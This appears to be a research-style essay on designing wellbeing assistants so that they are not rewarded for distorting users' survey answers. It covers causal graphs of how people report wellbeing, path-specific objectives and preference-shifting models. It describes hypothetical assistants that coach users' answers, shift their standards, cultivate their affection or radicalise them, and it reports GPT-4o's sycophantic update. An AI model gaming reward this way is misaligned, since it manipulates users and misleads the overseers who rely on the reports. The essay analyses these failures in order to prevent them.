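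In the second game, one player knows a number that another has to guess, and can gain points only by influencing the guess. With that influence removed, the first player had nothing to learn from, so it didn't learn to give honest hints either. A wellbeing assistant could have the same problem if the developer counted all of a user's beliefs about their own life as part of Z. The assistant would then get no credit for helping a user as a therapist might, by correcting the false belief that their colleagues dislike them.

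Sahbane and colleagues also tried shielding, which checks a policy for deception during training and rejects it if it fails. This produced the best honest policy in both games. Their check covered every possible situation, which would be impractical for real conversations. It looked for false beliefs, so coaching might well pass, because it may be true that contented people answer 8.

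## What must a causal model of the reporting process contain?

A path-specific score depends on the causal graph used to compute it. If a developer misplaces an arrow or leaves one out, the system may earn credit for changing how people answer, or no credit for improving their lives. The worked example uses only two paths, one through wellbeing (W) and one through the reporting process (Z), but each stands for many variables. Farquhar and colleagues warn that in real settings it is hard even to decide what the variables are. Psychological models of how people answer survey questions are a starting point.

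### From question to answer

*Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement* (Tourangeau and Rasinski, 1988) divides answering into four stages. Respondents interpret the question, retrieve relevant beliefs and feelings, combine these into a judgement, and report it. Reporting means choosing one of the available options, and sometimes editing the answer to fit earlier answers or sound more acceptable. The model is about attitudes, such as views on abortion, but rating one's life seems to require the same steps.

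*Reports of Subjective Well-Being* (Schwarz and Strack, 1999) proposes a similar model for wellbeing. People rating their lives as a whole often use their present mood as a shortcut. If their mood is weak or seems uninformative, they compare their life with a standard, such as their own past or other people's lives. They may edit their private judgement before reporting it.

In one experiment, satisfaction with marriage and satisfaction with life had a correlation of 0.32 when the question about life came first. The correlation rose to 0.67 when the marriage question came first, presumably because people still had their marriage in mind. But when an introduction presented the two questions as a pair, the correlation fell to 0.18. People seem to have taken the question about life to be about the rest of their lives.

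Another experiment helps separate standards from motives. People usually gave higher ratings to an interviewer than on a private questionnaire, but not when the interviewer was severely disabled, apparently because they hesitated to tell him how well their lives were going. When a disabled person instead sat in the room filling in his own questionnaire, people's private ratings rose, presumably because they compared their lives with his.

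Replication Index's *A Critical Review of Schwarz and Strack's (1999) "Reports of Subjective Well-Being"* calls much of this evidence weak and selectively cited, and most of the mood effects didn't replicate in later studies. *What do Subjective Well-Being Judgments Mean?* doubts that people typically think hard enough to make many comparisons. A developer therefore shouldn't rely on the size of the effects, but should still include an arrow in the graph even if the effect is weak, because training may exploit it in ways that no survey researcher has tried.

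### The nodes and their arrows

A fuller graph would have these nodes between the action and the report:

- **Circumstances**, such as sleep, income and friendships, affect people's feelings and their beliefs about their lives.
- **Feelings** affect the private judgement, and may affect circumstances later.
- **Beliefs about one's life** affect both feelings and the judgement.
- **Standards of comparison** affect how people judge their lives and how they feel about them.
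- **Self-knowledge** is how accurately people notice their feelings and remember their lives. It determines how closely the judgement reflects both.
- **The setting of the question** includes its wording, the questions before it and who is listening. It affects what people think about, which standards they use and how willing they are to be frank.
- **The private judgement** is what people think about their lives before they give an answer.
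- **Scale use** turns the judgement into a number.
- **Motives towards the asker** can change that number before people report it. Tourangeau (2018), in *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint*, acknowledges that the purely cognitive model neglected such social and motivational sources of error.

W no longer has a separate node, because its place in the graph depends on the theory of wellbeing. A hedonist would look for it in feelings, while a desire theorist would look mainly at circumstances and whether they match what the person wants. On the simple life-satisfaction theory, W is the private judgement, so the graph needs to separate that judgement from the report.

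The table shows which arrows from the action a developer might credit or block.

| Arrow from the action to | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Circumstances | Credited | The person's life improves, directly or through how they feel |
| Feelings | Credited | Feeling better usually counts, in proportion to how long it lasts |
| Beliefs about one's life | Disputed | Theories disagree about comfort from false or selective beliefs |
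| Standards | Disputed | They affect both feelings and answers |
| Self-knowledge | Disputed | The answer becomes more accurate, but the life may be no better |
| Scale use | Blocked | The same judgement leads to a different number |
| Motives towards the asker | Blocked | The number no longer matches the private judgement |
| Setting of the question | Blocked | The answer changes but the life doesn't |

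Even when an assistant's influence on the report runs through wellbeing itself, the report can overstate the effect. If an assistant cheers a user up for an hour before a monthly survey, the user may answer as if the whole month had felt like that hour. Schwarz and Strack mention the alternative of asking people how they feel at random moments. This would be harder for an assistant to exploit, but frequent questions can themselves affect the answers.

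### Noticing one's feelings

Suppose two users both have a wellbeing of 6. One overlooks much of what they enjoy and reports 5, while the other overlooks how tense they are and reports 7. An assistant teaches both to notice their feelings, and both now report 6. The assistant has influenced the reporting process by making it more accurate.

An assistant rewarded for reports would gain 1 point by teaching the first user and lose 1 by teaching the second. If it could tell them apart, it would learn to teach only the first. The average report would then rise from 6 to 6.5 without any improvement in either user's life, even though everything the assistant taught was accurate.

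Blocking the arrow from the action to self-knowledge removes this incentive, but it also removes credit for later benefits, such as when someone realizes how much they dread work and finds a better job. Blocking only the direct effect on the judgement would keep that credit. The system would then have a reason to help people understand how they feel, which seems much less worrying than a reason to change their standards.

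The harder problem is telling whether an assistant has improved users' self-knowledge or coached their answers. An assistant that keeps telling users to notice how content they are might be doing either. Better self-knowledge should lower some people's answers, whereas coaching should mostly raise them. This check is useful, but it fails if nearly all the users underrated their lives to begin with.

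Confidence isn't a good test either. In *Measurement reactivity in ambulatory assessment*, Ottenstein, Hasselhorn and Lischetzke (2024) asked 313 students about their mood either three or nine times a day for a week. The students became more certain about their mood ratings over the week, while their mood showed no overall trend. They may have come to know their moods better, but nine prompts a day increased certainty no more than three did, so they may just have got used to the questions. A coached user could be just as certain of a misleading answer.

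### Does answering change wellbeing?

Measurement reactivity occurs when measuring something changes either the thing itself or how people report it. Stone, Schneider and colleagues (2026) point out in *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures* that most studies can't tell the two effects apart, because that would require an objective measure of what people are reporting.

Amireault, Friedman and Huffman (2019), in *Reactivity to the Measurement of Psychological Well-Being in Older Adults*, tested whether answering wellbeing questions changes later answers by randomly assigning 94 people aged 60 or over to answer them once or twice. People answering for the second time, two to three weeks after the first, reported less purpose in life than people who answered only once (p = 0.03). The difference for personal growth was not statistically significant. Thinking about their purpose may have made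 people feel they had less of it, or they may have adopted a stricter idea of what counts as purpose.

Other studies have conflicting results. *How Does More Attention to Subjective Well-Being Affect Subjective Well-Being?* (Ludwigs, Lucas and colleagues, 2017) reports two studies, with 129 and 120 participants, in which wellbeing scores were higher at later surveys than at the first. *Panel Conditioning and Self-reported Satisfaction* (Van Landeghem, 2013) uses data from several countries and found that people rate their wellbeing lower as they gain experience of answering such questions. But *Panel Conditioning and Subjective Well-being*, which uses a large national survey, found very little evidence that average life satisfaction changes with time in the survey.

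The effect may also depend on the person. Ottenstein and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people with few depressive symptoms became happier when they answered questions often, while people with more symptoms became happier when they answered less often. Frequent surveys can also make people careless. Stone and colleagues cite a study in which the share of extremely fast answers rose from 3% to 8% over 49 surveys in a week.

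Answering a survey can change a person's later feelings, self-knowledge and use of the rating scale, so the graph needs arrows from each report to all three. Because causal graphs can't contain loops, the developer has to draw a new set of nodes for each survey. If the comparison group answers the same questions equally often, the effect of answering mostly cancels out. But if the assistant chooses when to ask, it can learn to ask whenever doing so raises later answers, so the developer should set the schedule.

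### One change in standards, three credits

Changing someone's standards can affect both how they feel and how they answer. Schwarz and Strack describe an experiment in which people recalled either good or bad events before rating their lives on a scale from 1 to 11. People who recalled recent events gave higher ratings if the events were good (8.9) than if they were bad (7.1). When the events were at least five years old, ratings were higher after bad events (8.5) than after good ones (7.5). People seem to have used the distant events as a standard, so their present lives looked good next to an unhappy past.

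Comparisons can also affect the lives people are judging. In a study of first-year college students that Schwarz and Strack cite, those who compared themselves with people doing better felt worse at first, but four months later they had adjusted better to college. The researchers didn't assign students to make these comparisons, so other differences between the students might explain the result.

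Suppose an assistant persuades a user to stop comparing their life with those of richer friends. The user feels better, which raises W by 0.3, and also judges the same life more generously, which adds 0.4 to the report through Z. The report rises by 0.7 in total. How much of that rise the assistant gets credit for depends on where the developer puts standards in the graph.

| Treatment of standards | Effects that count | Credit |
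|---|---|---|
| Part of W | Both | 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 |
| Part of Z | Neither, because the score holds standards at their default | 0 |
| Split | Only the effect on feelings | 0.3 |

Helping people sleep earns 0.5 under all three treatments. The system will therefore change people's standards if standards are part of W, and help them sleep if they are not.

For a hedonist, 0.3 is the correct credit. A supporter of the simple life-satisfaction theory might prefer 0.7, as long as the user sincerely judges their life to be that much better. A credit of 0 is wrong under both theories, but a developer might choose it anyway to prevent the system from gaining by changing what people expect from life.

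The split is also hard to make, because the developer has to know how much of the 0.7 came through feelings. If the developer mistakes more than half of the 0.4 for better feelings, the credit will exceed 0.5 and the system will change standards instead of helping. Even with a perfect split, a more persuasive assistant would change standards instead of helping if doing so could raise W by 0.6.

### Which arrows can experiments estimate?

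Researchers can estimate the effects of the setting by randomly varying the questions. In an experiment that Schwarz and Strack describe, people reported how much television they watched by choosing from one of two lists. One list ran from "up to half an hour" a day to "more than two and a half hours", and the other started at "up to two and a half hours". People who saw the shorter times were less satisfied with their leisure, apparently because the list gave them a standard of comparison that made their own viewing look excessive.

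Researchers can estimate some effects of motives by varying who receives the answer. Suppose an assistant raises the average report by 1.0 when users answer to the assistant, but by 0.7 when they answer anonymously to an outside organisation. The difference of 0.3 is the effect of motives if anonymity removes those motives entirely and changes nothing else. Researchers can also find the total effect of answering by randomly varying how often people answer, as Amireault and colleagues did.

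These experiments are less useful for studying influences that the user carries into every version of the survey. If the user has been taught what an 8 means, changing the order of the questions won't undo that, and vignettes and calibration questions can detect it only under further assumptions. Researchers also can't set someone's feelings or self-knowledge to a chosen level. Anything that makes people feel better may also change their beliefs or standards.

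The developer also has to stipulate which arrows in the model count as influence on wellbeing, because no experiment can settle whether being satisfied with a lower standard is a gain in wellbeing.

### A path that nobody drew

Suppose a developer blocks the arrows to scale use, standards and the setting, but forgets motives. Coaching now scores only 0.1, and help scores 0.5. A third action makes users fond of the assistant, so they don't want to disappoint it. This motive raises their answers by 0.6 without changing their wellbeing. Because the graph has no node for motives, the 0.6 is counted as wellbeing, and the system will seek its users' affection instead of helping them.

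If the model omits a path, an ordinary survey will contain whatever error that path happens to produce. Training an assistant makes the error larger because it reinforces the actions that use the path most effectively, so a pilot study with an untrained assistant may not reveal the problem.

Everitt and colleagues emphasise that causal influence diagrams encode their designers' assumptions, so one missing arrow can invalidate a proof that an incentive is absent. Including and blocking an unnecessary arrow does less damage, because if the assistant can't affect users' motives, holding them at their default leaves the credit unchanged. But the developer has more to estimate with each added node.

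The developer could instead credit the assistant only with gains that can be traced through named parts of the person's life, rather than subtracting known distortions from the report. For example, the developer could measure how much longer a user sleeps and credit the assistant with the usual benefit of that much sleep. Gaining the user's affection would then earn no credit, even if nobody had thought to include motives in the graph. But the assistant would also get no credit for benefits the developer hadn't anticipated, such as a renewed friendship. It could also gain credit by distorting the sleep measurements, so these would need their own graph.

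### Who should draw it?

The designers know the most about what the assistant can do, so they are well placed to spot paths such as emotional attachment. But a company that advertises its assistant's effect on wellbeing benefits from a graph that gives the assistant more credit. It could raise that credit from 0 to 0.7 by reclassifying standards, without changing the assistant or collecting new data.

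Users have the best claim to decide which standards matter in their own lives. Farquhar and colleagues call the choice of which parts of the world to protect from deliberate influence a complicated ethical decision. When an assistant works on a user's outlook, that choice is partly about the kind of person the user wants to become. But users who choose before they start may not understand what they are agreeing to, and after months of conversation the assistant may already have influenced their choice.

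An outside body, such as a regulator or an independent research institute, would have less reason to favour high scores. It could also run the surveys, which would weaken users' motives to please the assistant. But a single causal graph for everyone would impose one view of wellbeing on people who reasonably disagree.

It may be best to divide the choice of which paths to block among the outside body, designers and users. The outside body could require every developer to block the paths through scale use, motives and the setting, since hardly anyone would call changes in these a gain in wellbeing. Designers could add blocked paths specific to their system but not remove any. Users could choose how to treat beliefs and standards before they first use the assistant, with help from someone who has no stake in the result. They should be able to change their minds later, but only after discussing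 it with someone other than the assistant.

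## What can still distort reports when the system gains nothing by it?

If a developer draws the causal graph correctly and blocks every path through the reporting process (Z), the assistant gains nothing by changing how users answer. It may still change how they answer, because good advice can alter a user's standards as a side effect. The developer can also bring the problem back by releasing whichever version gets the best survey results.

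### Advice that also shifts standards

The worked example can be extended with a goal-setting programme that raises wellbeing (W) by 0.6, because users finish things they care about. The programme also introduces users to more ambitious people, so they judge their own lives more strictly, which lowers their answers by 0.4.

| Action | Wellbeing (W) | Reporting process (Z) | Report (Y) | Path-specific score |
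|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help | 6.5 | 0 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Coach | 6.1 | 0.9 | 7.0 | 6.1 |
| Goal-setting | 6.6 | −0.4 | 6.2 | 6.6 |

A system with a path-specific objective will correctly choose goal-setting, but anyone who reads the survey will think goal-setting is worse than help with sleep. Other good advice might make users rate their wellbeing more generously, and the survey would then overstate its benefit.

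These side effects add up when the most useful advice also tends to shift standards in one direction. If they were unrelated to how useful the advice was, they might roughly cancel out across many kinds of advice. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a user who happens to be most interested in content that would radicalise them. A recommender that selects content only for how much it interests this user will still radicalise them.

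Armstrong and Gorman show that the method can fail when useful and distorting effects go together. In one version of their mobile game, the cheap and expensive weapons are both swords. New players learn the same skills whichever sword their opponent uses, and only their opinion of the expensive one differs. A system that ignores the change of opinion then has no reason to choose the misleading opponent. In the version with the mace, the system may still choose that opponent, because the match that misleads players also teaches them a skill.

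Players who learn the skill without being misled are likely to be unusual. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who doesn't notice which weapon is stronger and buys the mace for its looks. The system might then choose everyone's opponents based on what this artist would buy. Similarly, the few users who set goals without becoming stricter may be people who rarely compare themselves with anyone, and they could be a poor guide to what helps other users.

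Incidental shifts should be easier to measure than shifts the assistant gains from. If goal-setting makes users stricter about everyone's life, they will rate both their own life and the fictional Maria's 0.4 lower, and a correction based on vignettes will recover the true 6.6. The correction fails if users become stricter only about themselves. But training won't favour ways of defeating the correction, though it would if the corrected score were the reward.

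### Picking the best version

That advantage disappears if the developer uses survey results to choose between versions. Suppose ten versions of an assistant differ by chance, and their effects on W and Z are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.3. On average, the version with the highest reports will score about 0.49 above the mean of all versions. Only about 0.05 of this will come from better lives and 0.44 from the way people answer, although nobody trained any version to change people's answers.

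Krueger and colleagues use the term auto-induced distributional shift for a change in an algorithm's inputs that its own behaviour causes. Such a shift can be good, as when a system that warns drivers of collisions changes its own data by preventing crashes. But a recommender can become more accurate by changing what its users like, or by driving away users whose clicks are hard to predict.

Driving users away can also distort a wellbeing survey. If half of an assistant's users answer 7 and half answer 5, the average is 6. If half of the less satisfied users then leave, the average rises to 6.33, although nobody's life or answer has changed. A developer can avoid this error by continuing to survey the people who left.

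Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden when a learner behaves as if it weren't there, for instance because training considers only the immediate reward. They tested whether a change in the training method could reveal such an incentive. In one test, an agent repeatedly plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, with these rewards:

| Previous move | Cooperate now | Defect now |
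|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 0 | 0.5 |
| Defected | −1 | −0.5 |

Defecting always adds 0.5 to the current round's reward but subtracts 1 from the next round's. The researchers trained agents only on the current round's reward, so the agents should have learned to defect, and under ordinary training they did.

The researchers then used population-based training, in which many agents learn in parallel and copies of the best fifth regularly replace the worst fifth. Large populations often learned to cooperate, especially when copying was more frequent, even though each agent's training still considered only the current round. Like coaching, cooperation here sacrifices something now to raise later scores.

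Agents sometimes learned to cooperate even when the researchers copied the best after every round, judging them on that round alone. Krueger and colleagues suggest that an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round, so it starts from a better position. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 in every round, while one that always defects earns −0.5, so the researchers copy the cooperator.

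A developer who compares assistants by today's survey could make the same mistake. An assistant that has coached its users for months will score well today, even if the developer ignores all earlier and later answers. Context swapping would help, because each version would inherit users whom other versions had coached. In the test, swapping brought cooperation close to its normal level, although cooperation still reached 20% in some runs with few agents and frequent copying.

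Q-learning, a standard learning method, can also reveal a hidden incentive without copying the best performers. In three of five runs, it led agents to cooperate about 80–90% of the time. These agents tended to repeat their previous move, so cooperation often coincided with the better starting position and looked more rewarding than it was.

In the recommender simulation, population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. It caused more change than ordinary training only when the recommenders were right more than 60% of the time, and less change below that level. A developer who tested only weak versions of an assistant might therefore miss the problem.

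### A release decision at OpenAI

Companies choose between versions of a model partly by users' reactions. Before a release, OpenAI runs A/B tests to compare users' responses to the old and new versions. The AI newsletter Interconnects reports that these tests measure the time people spend with the model and their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Thumbs ratings had also helped train the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which OpenAI withdrew because it was too sycophantic. Users' approval affected the decision to release it too, through an A/B test. That test was a poor check on the training, because a reply that earned a thumbs-up through flattery would do well in both.

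Some expert testers had doubts about the update. Their instructions were to focus on tone and style and didn't explicitly mention sycophancy, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a DeepLearning.AI news item. Even so, their testing came closer to catching the problem than the A/B tests did. OpenAI informally calls such testing "vibe checks", which Willison (2025) took as more evidence that the AI industry runs on "vibes".

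OpenAI also wrote, in a passage Willison quotes, that each of several changes "had looked beneficial individually" but may have contributed to sycophancy when combined. The same could happen with a wellbeing assistant. Suppose three changes each improve its advice and also add 0.2 to users' answers through Z. Each addition might be too small to cause concern, but the total would be 0.6.

The update is a mixed example of selection by a developer, because training had also rewarded the model for users' approval. But the case shows that a company can still go by users' approval after its own testers have warned it.

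A developer could instead choose between versions by their path-specific scores, or keep a separate measure that plays no part in training. But even a separate measure becomes a target if the developer keeps producing new versions until one passes. That version may pass because of a weakness in the measure rather than because it improved people's lives.

### Which version of the person decides?

Developers also have to decide which changes in people's standards they want to prevent. Carroll and colleagues study this with a model called a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process describes how an AI's actions change the state of the world, s, and scores the results with one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state, θ, which includes their preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects their judgement. The AI's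 action, a, can change both:

P(next s, next θ | s, θ, a)

R(θ) is the reward function of a person in state θ. The same action can be good under one state's reward function and bad under another's, so a definition of alignment has to specify which states' reward functions count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions.

| Definition | Standard used to judge the AI's actions | Main weakness |
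|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The one the person holds at each step | Can reward changing people so that they are easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The one they hold at the end | Ignores their earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The one they hold at the start | Can lock in views they would have outgrown |
| Natural shifts | The ones they would have held without the AI | Gives no credit for helping them improve their standards |
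| Constrained real-time reward | The one they hold at each step, provided the AI doesn't change how their standards develop | May rule out almost any action |
| Myopic reward | The current one, looking only one step ahead | Still allows quick influence, such as clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One the designer considers correct | The designer has to know which one is correct |
| ParetoUD | Every one the person could come to hold | May allow only inaction |

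In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob doesn't want this now and would score it −100. Once he had become a conspiracy theorist, he would score each further showing 100. Suppose doing nothing scores 0 by his original standard.

Under real-time reward, showing Bob conspiracy theories for three steps earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the AI converts him. Under final reward, one step is enough, because by the end Bob is a conspiracy theorist and approves of what the AI did. ParetoUD first rejects any policy that is worse than inaction by some standard Bob could hold. It then rejects any remaining policy if another is at least as good by every standard and better by at least one. Converting Bob is worse than inaction by his original standard, so the AI does nothing.

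The worked example is easier than Bob's case. Suppose coaching changes the user's standard, so that they rate any life 0.9 higher.

| Action | Rated by the original standard | Rated by the coached standard |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 6.0 | 6.9 |
| Help | 6.5 | 7.4 |
| Coach | 6.1 | 7.0 |

The user would prefer help under either standard, so ParetoUD chooses it. A system rewarded for the user's final report chooses coaching instead, because the user would rate help 6.5 by the original standard and coaching 7.0 by the coached one. Carroll and colleagues note that real-time reward can also lead to a policy other than the one on which all the standards agree.

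ParetoUD is less useful when an assistant changes what someone cares about. Suppose a user values a promotion at 1.0 and more time with their family at 0.2, until a talk with their sister reverses those values. Both goals are better than inaction under the old and new values, but neither is better than the other under both, so ParetoUD allows both and can't choose between them. If the promotion meant less time with the family and scored −0.3 under the new values, ParetoUD would rule it out, even though the user wants it now.

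Carroll and colleagues' examples show that each definition can fail, but not how often it would. A definition that does badly for Bob might work well for most users of a sleep programme. They also assume in their model that the designer knows every standard a person could reach and what would happen without the AI. They reply that this strengthens their case, because choosing a definition is difficult even with that knowledge.

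### Influence that people want

Some influence is welcome, as in education and therapy. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same mathematical structure can also fit a story in which the influence seems desirable. Bob's numbers could describe someone who dreads starting therapy and is later glad of every session, so a developer would need more than the numbers to tell the two cases apart.

Consent could plausibly distinguish the two cases, since the therapy client asked for help and Bob didn't ask for conspiracy theories. The model can't represent consent directly, because its reward functions evaluate the AI's actions but not the change from one standard to another. Carroll and colleagues suggest adding judgements about these changes, which they call meta-preferences. A user could then welcome help with caring less about status but refuse to be taught to expect less from life.

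Another of their examples shows how hard it is to decide whose consent counts. Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget this and order fast food. If the assistant's goal is her future satisfaction, it may have learned to soothe her worries about her health until she is content to eat badly. Alice ends up truly satisfied, but she would have been horrified by this outcome when she first asked for help.

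Alice's later approval can't justify the influence that produced it, but holding her to her original request would also be wrong if she had simply changed her mind. A developer could check the conversations to see how the change came about. If the assistant repeatedly played down the risks, her new request deserves less weight than if she had discussed her diet with a doctor. Consent is therefore most convincing when the user agrees in advance to a particular kind of change, understands how the assistant will bring it about and can stop at any time.

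Consent doesn't make the reports accurate. A user whose wellbeing is 6.1 but who answers 7.0 after coaching has overstated it by 0.9, whether or not they agreed to the coaching. Consent matters more on Sumner's theory, because it can help make someone's satisfaction autonomous, but it doesn't change how much pleasure a hedonist would count. It also doesn't prevent surveys from understating a benefit. Users might gladly choose the goal-setting programme, knowing that it would make them more demanding, but a developer who looked only at their survey answers would replace it with help for their sleep.
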